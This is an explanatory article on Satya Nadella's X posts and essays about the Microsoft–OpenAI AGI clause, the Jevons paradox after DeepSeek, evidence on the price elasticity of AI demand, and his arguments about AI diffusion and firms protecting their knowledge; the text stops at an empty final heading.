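# Satya Nadella's X posts on AGI, AI diffusion and the OpenAI partnership

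## The account and its posts on the OpenAI partnership

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive since 2014 and also the chair of its board, posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @satyanadella. Most of his posts are product news, such as a new model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service, or a new feature in Copilot, its family of AI assistants. Since 2025 he has also used the account to argue about what AI is for and who should gain from it. He also publishes the longer arguments on LinkedIn and on sn scratchpad, a personal site he began in December 2025.

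Nadella also discusses these subjects in interviews and on Microsoft's quarterly earnings calls, and the company issues its own statements. Press reports often don't distinguish these sources from his posts, which causes confusion about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Microsoft's main AI partner. The contract terms come from company statements and the explanations mostly from earnings calls, while his posts are short and mostly friendly.

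Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most of the cognitive work a person can. There is no agreed test for it, which is the source of much of the dispute over Nadella's statements. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI in more economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nadella has proposed 10% economic growth as the measure. AI companies more often report their progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks they use to score and compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. Few companies can build one, and Nadella has warned against an economy that a few such models dominate. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its makers into ordinary use across firms, industries and countries.

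Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. By October 2025 its investment had reached about $13.75 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*. In return it received a licence to OpenAI's technology, which it sells through Azure and builds into Copilot. The contract also had an unusual term, the AGI clause, which tied Microsoft's rights to whether AGI had arrived. The two companies rewrote it twice in six months.

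| | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, an independent expert panel verifies it | The published terms no longer depend on it |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, but only to models made before AGI | To 2032, later models included; exclusive until AGI | To 2032, non-exclusive |
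| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | The same share, until the panel verifies AGI | The same share to 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |
| Stake and purchases | Stake of 32.5% before recent funding rounds | Stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion; OpenAI to buy $250 billion more of Azure services | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |

### The old clause and the posts of 2023 to 2025

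In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pieces together the clause's history from OpenAI's own web pages. He shows that OpenAI announced in July 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The deal excluded any technology that came after AGI. The Charter's definition was the only public guide to what counted as AGI, and Willison objects that a contract needs something more concrete.

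The companies had agreed on a more concrete test but had not published it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test measures earning power, so it can give a different result from the Charter's test. A system might outdo people at most paid work but earn little because the market is so competitive, and a very popular product might earn the money without outdoing people at most work. The agreement also required only that the systems be able to generate the profits, not that OpenAI had already earned them, so someone still had to judge whether the systems could do so.

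Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI early, based on one high-performing model. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined an extreme case in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and cuts them off. The investors would have no legal recourse because they had agreed to those terms.

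Nadella's best-known posts date from this first stage. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board abruptly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that it lacked confidence in him. Nadella put out a statement the same day, which Business Insider quoted from X. Without mentioning Altman, he pointed to a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" and said that Microsoft would "remain committed to our partnership, and to Mira and the team". Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had become interim chief executive that day.

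In his second, much bolder statement, Nadella (2023) again said he was committed to the partnership and looked forward to getting to know Emmett Shear, whom the board had by then put in charge. He then announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who had resigned over the dismissal, would join Microsoft "to lead a new advanced AI research team", and that other OpenAI staff would come with them. A saved copy of the post is timestamped 7:53 UTC on 20 November. That was shortly before midnight on the 19th at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, which explains why accounts differ over the date.

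By the evening of 21 November, Altman was returning to OpenAI under a new board instead of joining Microsoft. Microsoft's blog collected all of Nadella's statements on one page, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023). In the last statement, he called the changes to the board a "first essential step" towards more stable and better-informed governance. On the same page, Altman credited Nadella's support for the return.

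The three statements mostly reassure customers and shareholders that Microsoft's products will keep working, whoever runs OpenAI. None of them mentions AGI, although the board that had just removed Altman without warning could also declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, which would cut Microsoft off from later models. Nadella's remark about governance comes closest to addressing that risk.

The 2025 posts are lighter. In January, the month Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, Altman posted a selfie with Nadella and promised that the next phase of the partnership would be "much better than anyone is ready for". Nadella replied that he was looking forward to all that was ahead, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Teases 'Next Phase' of Microsoft Partnership*, but neither man gave any terms.

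When OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in August 2025, Nadella posted that it was launching that day in Copilot, in GitHub Copilot (the version for programmers) and on Azure. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, xAI, replied, "OpenAI is going to eat Microsoft alive." Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Warns Microsoft That Its Partner, OpenAI, Is About to Eat It Alive* reproduces the reply and dates it 7 August 2025. Nadella answered, "People have been trying for 50 years and that's the fun of it!" He added a line about innovating, partnering and competing, and said he was excited to have Grok 4, xAI's model, on Azure.

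GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, read the last part as a subtle reminder that Musk was a Microsoft partner too, since Microsoft had agreed in May to host Grok on Azure. Musk was also suing Microsoft and OpenAI at the time over what he alleged was a de facto AI monopoly. The joke did not address Musk's point. Microsoft and OpenAI were then renegotiating their contract, and two days earlier Amazon had announced that its cloud would host two OpenAI models. Amazon could host them because they were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

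### The agreement of 28 October 2025

On 11 September, five weeks after the exchange with Musk, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in a three-sentence joint statement that they had signed a non-binding memorandum (OpenAI, 2025). They announced the full agreement on 28 October, again in a joint statement rather than a post by Nadella, and that statement does not quote him.

Under the terms OpenAI (2025) set out, the agreement kept the AGI clause but removed most of its risk to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran to 2032 and covered models made after AGI, so a declaration of AGI could no longer end its access. OpenAI kept the power to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The statement did not name the panel's members or the standard they would apply.

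Several things still hung on the panel's verdict:

- Microsoft's licence was exclusive only until AGI. So was Azure's position as the sole host of OpenAI's API, the interface through which developers build its models into their own software.
- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, though it could now spread the payments over a longer time.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would lapse on verification, or in 2030 if that came first.

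The clause had been about access to technology but was now mostly about money and exclusivity. A verified declaration could still help OpenAI and hurt Microsoft.

The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, set well above what training the leading models of the day had required. In exchange Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts and any claim on OpenAI's consumer hardware.

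Most commentators thought Microsoft had done well from the deal. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Bloomberg had described Microsoft as the biggest holdout among OpenAI's investors. Microsoft's 27% stake, valued at $135 billion, was worth roughly ten times what it had invested and implied a value of about $500 billion for OpenAI. Nolan counted the expert panel as a win for Microsoft. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told her that giving up cloud exclusivity was a "major concession", but that Microsoft had been struggling to honour the exclusivity arrangement anyway and that long-term rights to the technology outweighed the loss. Microsoft's shares rose 2% that day, taking its market value back above $4 trillion.

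Kerravala uses "cloud exclusivity" loosely here. Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing had ended in January 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports. Microsoft then had a right of first refusal, which it lost in October. It kept the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, which was worth more to Azure's sales.

Nadella's own comments were spoken. On the day of the announcement he discussed the deal and definitions of AGI in a live interview on TBPN, a daily technology show, according to the show's summary site, TBPN Digest (2025). The next day he told analysts that he felt "pretty good" about AI's progress but did not expect AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract". CRN, a trade publication for technology resellers, reported the remark in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. As the qualifier indicates, Nadella was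 talking about a contractual threshold rather than making a general forecast about AI. Microsoft kept its exclusivity and its revenue share for as long as nobody reached that threshold. He may well have believed what he said, but it was also the answer Microsoft's shareholders would have wanted.

### From the February statement to the amendment of April 2026

The October terms came under strain within four months. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, chiefly Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. The same day Microsoft and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that nothing had changed. It said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive and that Azure was still the only host for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory from one request to the next, even for requests that arose from OpenAI's work with Amazon. It also said that the definition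 of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged, but did not give the definition. The companies said that their agreements had always allowed for collaborations like the one with Amazon. However, Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, noted that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal before letting it pass.

The assurance held until 27 April, exactly two months later, when the companies announced an amendment in another joint statement. Microsoft published it as *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, and OpenAI also posted it on its own site. Microsoft's licence still ran to 2032 but was no longer exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, although new products would normally ship first on Azure.

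Under the amendment, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products on Azure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presented this as what Microsoft got in exchange for losing exclusivity. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same rate, which Ars Technica gave as 20% in *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), but they were now subject to a cap that the companies did not disclose.

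Commentators paid most attention to the statement that these payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took it to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge, Ars Technica and Directions on Microsoft read it similarly. The published terms support that reading, since Microsoft had no exclusivity left for AGI to end, and AGI could no longer stop the revenue share. But the amendment does not contain the word AGI, and it does not mention Microsoft's rights to the research methods, which had been due to lapse on the panel's verdict or in 2030. Nothing the companies have published makes clear whether the panel's verdict could still end those rights.

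Whether Microsoft gained from the trade depends partly on when one expects AGI. Under the October terms, the revenue share would have run, with no stated cap, until the panel verified AGI. Guaranteed payments to 2030 are therefore preferable if one expected that to happen within a year or two. But if the contractual threshold was a long way off, as Nadella believed in October, Microsoft gave up open-ended income and lasting exclusivity in return for certainty and an end to its own payments. Neither side of the trade can be valued precisely because the cap is undisclosed.

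Nadella explained the amendment two days later, on Microsoft's quarterly earnings call. Kirk Materne of the investment bank Evercore was the only analyst who asked about it (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Nadella replied that he always looks for a "win-win construct" in a partnership, and then listed what Microsoft still had: a "royalty free" frontier model, with rights to it until 2032; OpenAI as a large customer for both ordinary computing and AI chips; and its equity in OpenAI (Microsoft, 2026). Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, added that the predictability of the revenue share through 2030 was "a real positive".

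Nadella's remark about the licence, "we fully plan to exploit it", made headlines. eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal* (2026) shortened it to a plan to "fully exploit it" and observed that Nadella did not sound like someone mourning lost exclusivity. The word sounds more predatory in a headline than in the transcript. In business, exploiting a licence ordinarily means making commercial use of it, and Nadella had given examples earlier in the call, such as changes to Copilot that built on OpenAI's technology to improve results and cut costs.

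He also attributed the change to customers now expecting a choice of models. Figures from the same call partly support this. More than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, and the number using models from both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had doubled in a quarter. This demand for several suppliers makes exclusive rights to OpenAI's models less valuable to Microsoft.

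Microsoft also still depended heavily on OpenAI as a customer. It reported on the call that its commercial backlog, the revenue customers have committed to but Microsoft has yet to earn, was $627 billion. That was up 99% in a year with OpenAI included and 26% without it. If OpenAI could not pay for the computing it had ordered, the damage to Microsoft would go well beyond the value of its shares in OpenAI.

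### Since April 2026

Microsoft has used the freedom that the two agreements gave it. In June it presented its own frontier models. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) credits the rewritten contract for this, though the October terms already allowed Microsoft to build such models independently. On the July earnings call, Nadella argued against relying on any single model: "You can't be subject to the refusals of one model" (CRN, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). He said that the number of customers using models from several providers had grown fivefold since the start of the year, and that Microsoft's catalogue had passed 11,000 models.

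Customer counts are a poor guide to revenue, though, because thousands of customers may try a second model while one very large customer and partner accounts for most of it. In August, Corden (2026) reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* that an analysis of Microsoft's filings attributed about 70% of the company's AI revenue to OpenAI. Nadella also still announces OpenAI's releases. Scott (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal that on 3 September Nadella said early customers were already using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just launched.

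## The January 2025 post on Jevons paradox

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it said could match o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released the previous year. DeepSeek had reportedly spent only $5.6 million developing V3, the model it had released a month earlier, while OpenAI had spent about $100 million training GPT-4. If a good model could be built that cheaply, American companies might have been spending far too much on chips and data centres.

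The fear reached the stock market a week later, on Monday 27 January. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was down 13% before the US market opened, and Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were each down 3% to 4% at one point, according to *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win* (Rogelberg, 2025).

Nadella's answer on X began "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that as AI became more efficient and accessible, its use would "skyrocket", "turning it into a commodity we just can't get enough of". He linked to Wikipedia's page on the paradox, as NPR's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) noted, and posted the same text on LinkedIn. The post didn't mention DeepSeek or Microsoft's shares, though most readers would have seen the connection. He had sounded more wary the week before at the World Economic Forum in Davos,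 where he called DeepSeek's model "super impressive" and said that people should take developments in China "very, very seriously".

### Jevons on coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, when many people in Britain worried that the country would run out of coal. Optimists expected more efficient steam engines to make the supply last longer, but Jevons thought "the very contrary is the truth." James Watt's engine had needed less coal for a given job than earlier engines, and Britain had gone on to burn far more coal.

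The economist Shane Greenstein explains the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, a Digitopoly column he wrote in spring 2025. A more efficient engine makes each turn of a wheel cheaper, so factories find more uses for turning wheels and buy more engines. This extra demand always reduces the amount of coal saved, but the paradox occurs only if it exceeds the saving and total coal use rises. To apply the argument to AI, Greenstein replaces coal with GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and turns of the wheel with runs of an algorithm.

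Jevons meant this as a warning. He believed Britain would use up its cheap coal sooner and "contract to her former littleness". Nadella used the same mechanism without his pessimism, which is understandable, since Microsoft sells the computing whose use would grow.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor *g*, so that the same chips do *g* times as much AI work, and that competition brings the price of the work down by the same factor. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by 1%. If *e* stays constant, the amount of AI work demanded rises by a factor of *g*^*e*. Each piece of work now needs only 1/*g* as much computing, so the total computing used changes by

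*g*^*e* ÷ *g* = *g*^(*e* − 1).

Total spending on AI changes by the same factor, because the price of the work has also fallen by *g*. Computing and spending therefore rise only if *e* is greater than 1. For a tenfold gain in efficiency the results are:

| Elasticity *e* | AI work demanded | Computing used and total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times the old level | 0.32 of the old level |
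| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

Use grows strongly in every row, even the one where two-thirds of the old computing capacity is no longer needed. "Use will skyrocket" is therefore a weaker claim than Jevons's, and it could come true even if the shareholders who sold on 27 January were right that fewer chips would be needed.

Investors cared about an even stronger claim, that spending on data centres will pay off. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, suppliers would sell much more without earning a better margin if the price fell as fast as the cost, as the calculation assumes.

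Nadella may have used "commodity" only to mean something that everybody uses. In economics, though, a commodity is a good that buyers regard as the same whoever sells it, such as wheat or copper. Competition keeps the price of such a good close to its cost, so Microsoft would find it harder to earn high margins on AI if AI became a commodity in this sense.

High margins also weaken the case for a boom in computing. Suppose sellers keep part of the tenfold saving and cut the price only to a third of its previous level. With an elasticity of 1.5, demand rises 5.2 times, revenue rises 1.7 times and the computing needed falls by nearly half. That would suit companies selling AI services, including Microsoft, but it would be bad for Nvidia and for anyone who had built data centres in expectation of a shortage, which also includes Microsoft.

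### How economists read the post

The Economist's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* conceded that the logic, "however self-serving", had some merit. It gave the example of lighting, where a modern LED produces up to 110 lumens per watt, against about 0.06 for a Babylonian oil lamp, and people have responded by lighting almost everything. But The Economist thought that technology bosses "still ought to worry", because the paradox is an extreme case of what economists call a rebound effect, in which extra use cancels some of the saving from better efficiency. In the table's top row, a tenfold gain would have cut computing by 90% if demand had stayed the same. Computing falls by 68% instead, so the rebound cancels about a quarter of the saving. The Jevons paradox occurs only when the rebound is larger than the whole saving.

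The University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center made a similar point about elasticity in *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), calling the idea that demand would soar by enough "at best, questionable". It was more concerned about competition, a problem that more demand for AI does not address. Investors had valued the big technology companies on the assumption that they would earn something close to monopoly profits from AI, but DeepSeek had suggested that the market would be much more crowded.

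Greenstein read Nadella more charitably, as telling analysts to stop assuming that efficiency must reduce demand for GPUs, which is a modest and correct claim. He also pointed out that Microsoft had put tens of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure and wanted people to interpret the news in its favour. His best argument for continued demand was that companies need GPUs to run models as well as to train them, so lower running costs could increase demand for running models even if training needed fewer chips.

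### Estimates of the elasticity

Economists have since tried to measure how demand for language models responds to price. Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used price differences between companies hosting the same open-weight model. They compared how many tokens each host handled as prices changed, holding the model and the day constant, and estimated an elasticity of 1.11. That is just above the threshold, but it overstates the response of the whole market because a customer who moves to a cheaper host raises that host's sales without adding to total use. The team, which includes two Microsoft employees, therefore interpreted the result as evidence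 against a short-run Jevons paradox. They left the long run open, since firms may take years to decide what to use AI for.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) later re-estimated the elasticity using OpenRouter's own detailed records instead of figures scraped from its website. With similar controls, they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

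Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI*, compared different models instead and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This estimate is biased low because expensive models tend to be better, which attracts customers. The study also found some signs of the paradox among cheap, fast models, which developers built into many more products as prices fell.

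None of these studies measures how total use responds over several years when AI in general gets cheaper, which is what Nadella was talking about. But they do make it hard to argue that lower prices alone would raise demand enough to fill the data centres.

### Cheaper models or better ones

Total use has grown rapidly. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 2.2 trillion tokens in January 2025 and 483 trillion in September 2026, about 217 times as many. Some of this growth comes from customers moving to OpenRouter from elsewhere. Nagle and Yue (2025) put its market share at just under 1% in late 2025, and estimates for 2026 are about 2%. But the rest of the market is growing too, and Google said in May 2026 that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month.

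Spending has risen as well. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports estimates by analysts at the consultancy Bain that the cost of a token halved during 2025 while the number used grew by 450%. Together, those changes would make spending 2.75 times as high. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called the trend "Jevons paradox in action".

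If lower prices had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5, well above the threshold of 1 for Jevons paradox. But Bain's analysts attribute much of the growth to companies upgrading to more capable models instead of keeping the savings, and to each query using more tokens as AI agents took on more complex tasks.

The OpenRouter figures allow a rough check. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski found that the average price customers actually paid fell by about half between January 2024 and April 2026. Even if the whole fall came after January 2025, price alone could explain the 41-fold rise in tokens between then and April 2026 only if the elasticity were above 5. With an elasticity of 1.11, halving the price would only slightly more than double use.

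The answer changes if one holds quality fixed. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. With a fall that large, a 41-fold rise in use implies an elasticity of only about 0.5, although the periods for price and use don't quite match. But customers mostly moved to better models, and the average price they paid fell much less. Neither calculation isolates the effect of price, because price and quality were changing together.

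Agents account for much of the growth. The share of OpenRouter's tokens from requests in which a model called an outside tool, such as a database or a program that runs code, rose from 0.3% in January 2025 to 76.8% in September 2026. The share had stayed between 8% and 9% for four months before Anthropic released a much more capable version of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late September 2025, and it then rose every month. That timing suggests that better products mattered more than price. Agents don't explain all of the growth, since tokens from other requests also grew about 50-fold over the whole period.

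Agents also make token counts a poor measure of useful work or computing. In OpenRouter's sample, an agent's request used about 48,000 tokens on average, compared with 9,500 for requests that involved neither agents nor coding. Many of an agent's tokens are repeated text that the system retrieves from storage instead of processing again, which costs much less.

Some evidence suggests that low prices have a separate effect. Demirer and colleagues tracked use in the weeks around several model releases in 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading coding model, took customers almost one for one from its predecessor. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was less capable than the best models of its day but fast and cheap, and total use grew as customers adopted it. This is consistent with low prices bringing in new uses, though other events in the same weeks could have contributed. The two causes can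 also work together, since few companies would let an agent use tens of thousands of tokens per request at 2023 prices.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds almost no steady decline in the price of flagship models, although prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of model and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, which doesn't fit well with Nadella's prediction that AI would become a commodity we can't get enough of.

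The "commodity" half of Nadella's prediction has so far been wrong, at least in the economist's sense of the word. On OpenRouter in April 2026, closed models, whose makers keep the parameters private, accounted for 85% of spending but only 52% of tokens. Spending had also become more concentrated among a few model makers since the start of 2024. Both are good for those companies' margins.

OpenAI accounts for most of the recent growth in Microsoft's backlog, so Microsoft's return on its own investment depends heavily on whether OpenAI can pay for the computing it has ordered.

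## Essays on how AI spreads and which companies gain

OpenAI can pay for that computing only if enough businesses outside the technology industry find AI worth buying. Nadella wrote three essays between December 2025 and July 2026 about how that might happen and who would profit. He first asked the public to give AI a fair hearing, and by July he was warning businesses that the companies selling them AI might be taking their most valuable knowledge.

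### "Slop vs sophistication" and the bubble test

Nadella published "Looking Ahead to 2026" on his site on 29 December 2025 and shared it on LinkedIn. He wrote that AI had moved past discovery and was entering a phase of "widespread diffusion". He said models were improving faster than people's ability to get real-world results from them, a gap he called "model overhang", according to Storyboard18's *Satya Nadella flags model overhang risk in 2026* (2025). Companies would have to build whole systems around the models to close that gap.

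He also said that the industry needed society's permission to use so much scarce energy, computing power and talent, and would earn it only by showing results. That concession got less attention than his line "We need to get beyond the arguments of slop vs sophistication". "Slop" is slang for low-quality material made with AI. The Windows Central headline *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella really wants you to stop calling AI "slop"* (2026) presented this as a complaint about a word. In the full sentence, Nadella was asking how people should relate to one another once they all have "cognitive amplifier tools".

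Within days "Microslop" was trending on X. A 2 January post about the essay drew 11.4 million views in five days, and several users replied with "Microslop" memes and parody logos, according to Know Your Meme. Even Techdirt's *Microsoft CEO Laments Criticism Of "AI Slop"*, which didn't defend Microsoft, called the essay "fairly innocuous". The anger was mostly about products. Windows Central complained that Microsoft had put AI into every app regardless of quality, and that simple features such as automatic subtitles didn't work. TechRadar's *Satya Nadella wants us to stop calling AI "slop"* reported that many users felt Microsoft had forced AI on them. Microsoft later banned the nickname from its Copilot Discord server, then lifted the ban after users found ways around it, according to Computeractive's *Microslop* (2026).

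The users had a point, because installing Copilot on every Windows PC spreads the software without showing that anyone benefits. By Nadella's own account, only benefits would earn society's permission.

He offered a clearer test for an AI bubble on 20 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in a conversation with Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock. He said AI's benefits had to be "much more evenly spread" for it not to be a bubble, and that a "telltale sign" of one would be people talking only about technology firms. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he wanted to hear about, for example, a successful drug that AI had helped through clinical trials. Headlines such as The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) presented this as a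 warning, but he also said he was confident that AI would spread faster than earlier technologies and raise growth around the world.

*Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet* (Angelo, 2026) presents the remarks alongside a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which 56% said their companies were getting nothing out of AI and only 10% to 12% reported benefits to revenue or costs. Nadella's explanation was that companies first have to reorganise work around the technology, which is harder for large firms than for new ones.

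His test also differs from what investors usually mean by a bubble, which is prices that future profits can't justify. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s left the country with a useful network and many shareholders with heavy losses. Microsoft's investment needs wide diffusion to pay off, but wide diffusion doesn't guarantee that it will.

Nadella told Fink that token prices fall by half about every three months. That is roughly right for a model of fixed quality. Demirer and colleagues found that such prices fell a thousandfold over two years, which is equivalent to halving every 2.4 months.

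Near the end of the conversation he raised what he called the "sovereignty of a firm". He thought this depended mainly on whether a company could put its tacit knowledge, the things its staff know but may never have written down, into a model it controlled. A company that couldn't was "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere". He thought the location of the data centre mattered least, although European governments worry about where their data is stored. His next two essays, both on X, develop the idea of a firm's sovereignty.

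### Human capital, token capital and the learning loop

In "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", posted on 14 June 2026, Nadella argued that earlier technology helped people do their work, but AI can also absorb their knowledge, which can then be sold to everyone else. Climateer Investing's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026), a blog post that reproduces most of the essay, interprets it as a direct attack on Anthropic and OpenAI.

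Nadella thinks every company will need both human capital, which is the knowledge, judgement and relationships of its people, and token capital, which is the AI capability it builds and owns. The two grow together in a learning loop. Staff use an AI system and correct its mistakes, the corrections improve the system, and the better system improves the staff's work. He calls this a "hill climbing machine". In computing, hill climbing means making a small change, keeping it if the score goes up, and repeating.

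Take an insurer whose home policies cover burst pipes but not slow leaks. Its experienced adjusters can usually tell the difference from a few photographs and a plumber's invoice. To follow Nadella's plan, the insurer would build three things:

- Private evals, which are its own tests of whether the AI gets the results it wants. It might use 500 old claims for which it knows the right decision.
- A private reinforcement learning environment, where a model practises on real cases and gets a reward for good decisions.
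- A knowledge base of past decisions and the reasons for them, which staff and AI systems can both search.

The evals matter most, because hill climbing needs a score and no public benchmark measures whether this insurer pays the right claims. But if the insurer scores its system on keeping payouts low, the loop will make the system better at rejecting valid claims.

Nadella judges whether a company is in control by whether it can replace a "generalist" model without losing the "company veteran" expertise in its system. The insurer could pass only part of this test. Its evals, case records and knowledge base would work with a new model. But training changes one model's parameters, and the insurer can't simply transfer those changes to another model. It would have to train the new model, and if the old one was closed and ran on someone else's servers, the insurer would probably have no copy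 to fall back on.

He also claims that companies that build a loop early will have an advantage that is hard to copy, however good new models become. That is doubtful, because if next year's general models can recognise a slow leak without special training, a competitor that never built a loop will catch up at once. The insurer would keep its lead only where it has information unavailable to a general model, such as which local plumbers inflate their invoices.

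In the essay's political argument, Nadella compares AI with globalisation. He writes that outsourcing hollowed out whole industrial economies while the GDP numbers "looked fine on the surface". He fears that a few AI models will now capture the returns while other industries' knowledge becomes a commodity, and he predicts that this will be politically unacceptable.

GDP doesn't show who gets the income, but this is an awkward point for Nadella to make because he proposes to judge AI by economic growth. His comparison with outsourcing also leaves out customers. Outsourcing gave shoppers cheaper goods, and if every insurer could buy the same expertise in judging leaks, competition might lower premiums, benefiting policyholders even as insurers lost an advantage. Nadella's fear would come true only if the model makers were few and powerful enough to keep the savings for themselves. The growing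 concentration of spending on OpenRouter suggests that this is possible.

### The Reverse Information Paradox

Four weeks later, in *The Reverse Information Paradox*, Nadella (2026) discussed how a company's knowledge gets out. He started from a 1962 paper in which the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why free markets invest too little in research, partly because information is hard to sell. Suppose a consultant offers the insurer a new rule for spotting fraud. The insurer can't tell what the rule is worth until it has seen it, but then it no longer needs to pay. Patents partly solve this problem by letting an inventor reveal an idea and still own it.

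In Arrow's paradox the seller risks giving knowledge away, but Nadella argues that with AI the buyer does. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, sets out his argument in detail. To get good decisions from a model, the insurer has to explain how it judges claims. It gives away more knowledge in what he calls "exhaust": the prompts people write, the tools their AI agents use and, above all, the corrections people make when the model is wrong. One correction reveals little, but 10,000 might reveal rules that the adjusters couldn't have written down themselves. If the provider trained its next model on those corrections, the insurer would have paid for the first model and also given up knowledge that every other insurer could then buy.

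Nadella's answer is a "trust boundary" around everything a company uses to learn, which nothing may cross without the company's consent. He gives five safeguards, all beginning with C:

| Safeguard | Nadella's advice | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Write private evals; keep ownership of records, feedback and the right to use model outputs | Keep its 500 test claims and all corrections in its own storage |
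| Capability | Train or tune models inside the company's own protected part of the cloud | Train a claims model there, out of the model maker's reach |
| Choice | Be able to carry on if any one model disappears | Run the test claims regularly on a second provider's model |
| Cost | Keep the software that assigns work to models independent of any one model | Send simple claims to a cheap model and disputed ones to an expensive model |
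| Compound | Combine the other four into a learning loop | Use each month's corrections to improve the next month's decisions |

He also objects to restrictions on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. At Davos he had advised companies to build their own models this way. In the July essay he finds it "ironic" that AI companies rely on fair use to train on public data but restrict their customers from distilling, while reserving the right to learn from how customers use the product. He expects businesses to demand the right to train their own models on the outputs they pay for.

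AI companies can reasonably defend their restrictions on distillation. Each answer reveals a little of what an expensive model can do, and a competitor that collected enough answers could make a cheap copy. AI companies therefore still face Arrow's original paradox, and the restrictions protect them somewhat as a patent protects an inventor. This defence is more convincing when the restrictions apply to a rival AI company than when they apply to an insurer that wants a small model for sorting claims.

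### What providers' terms allow

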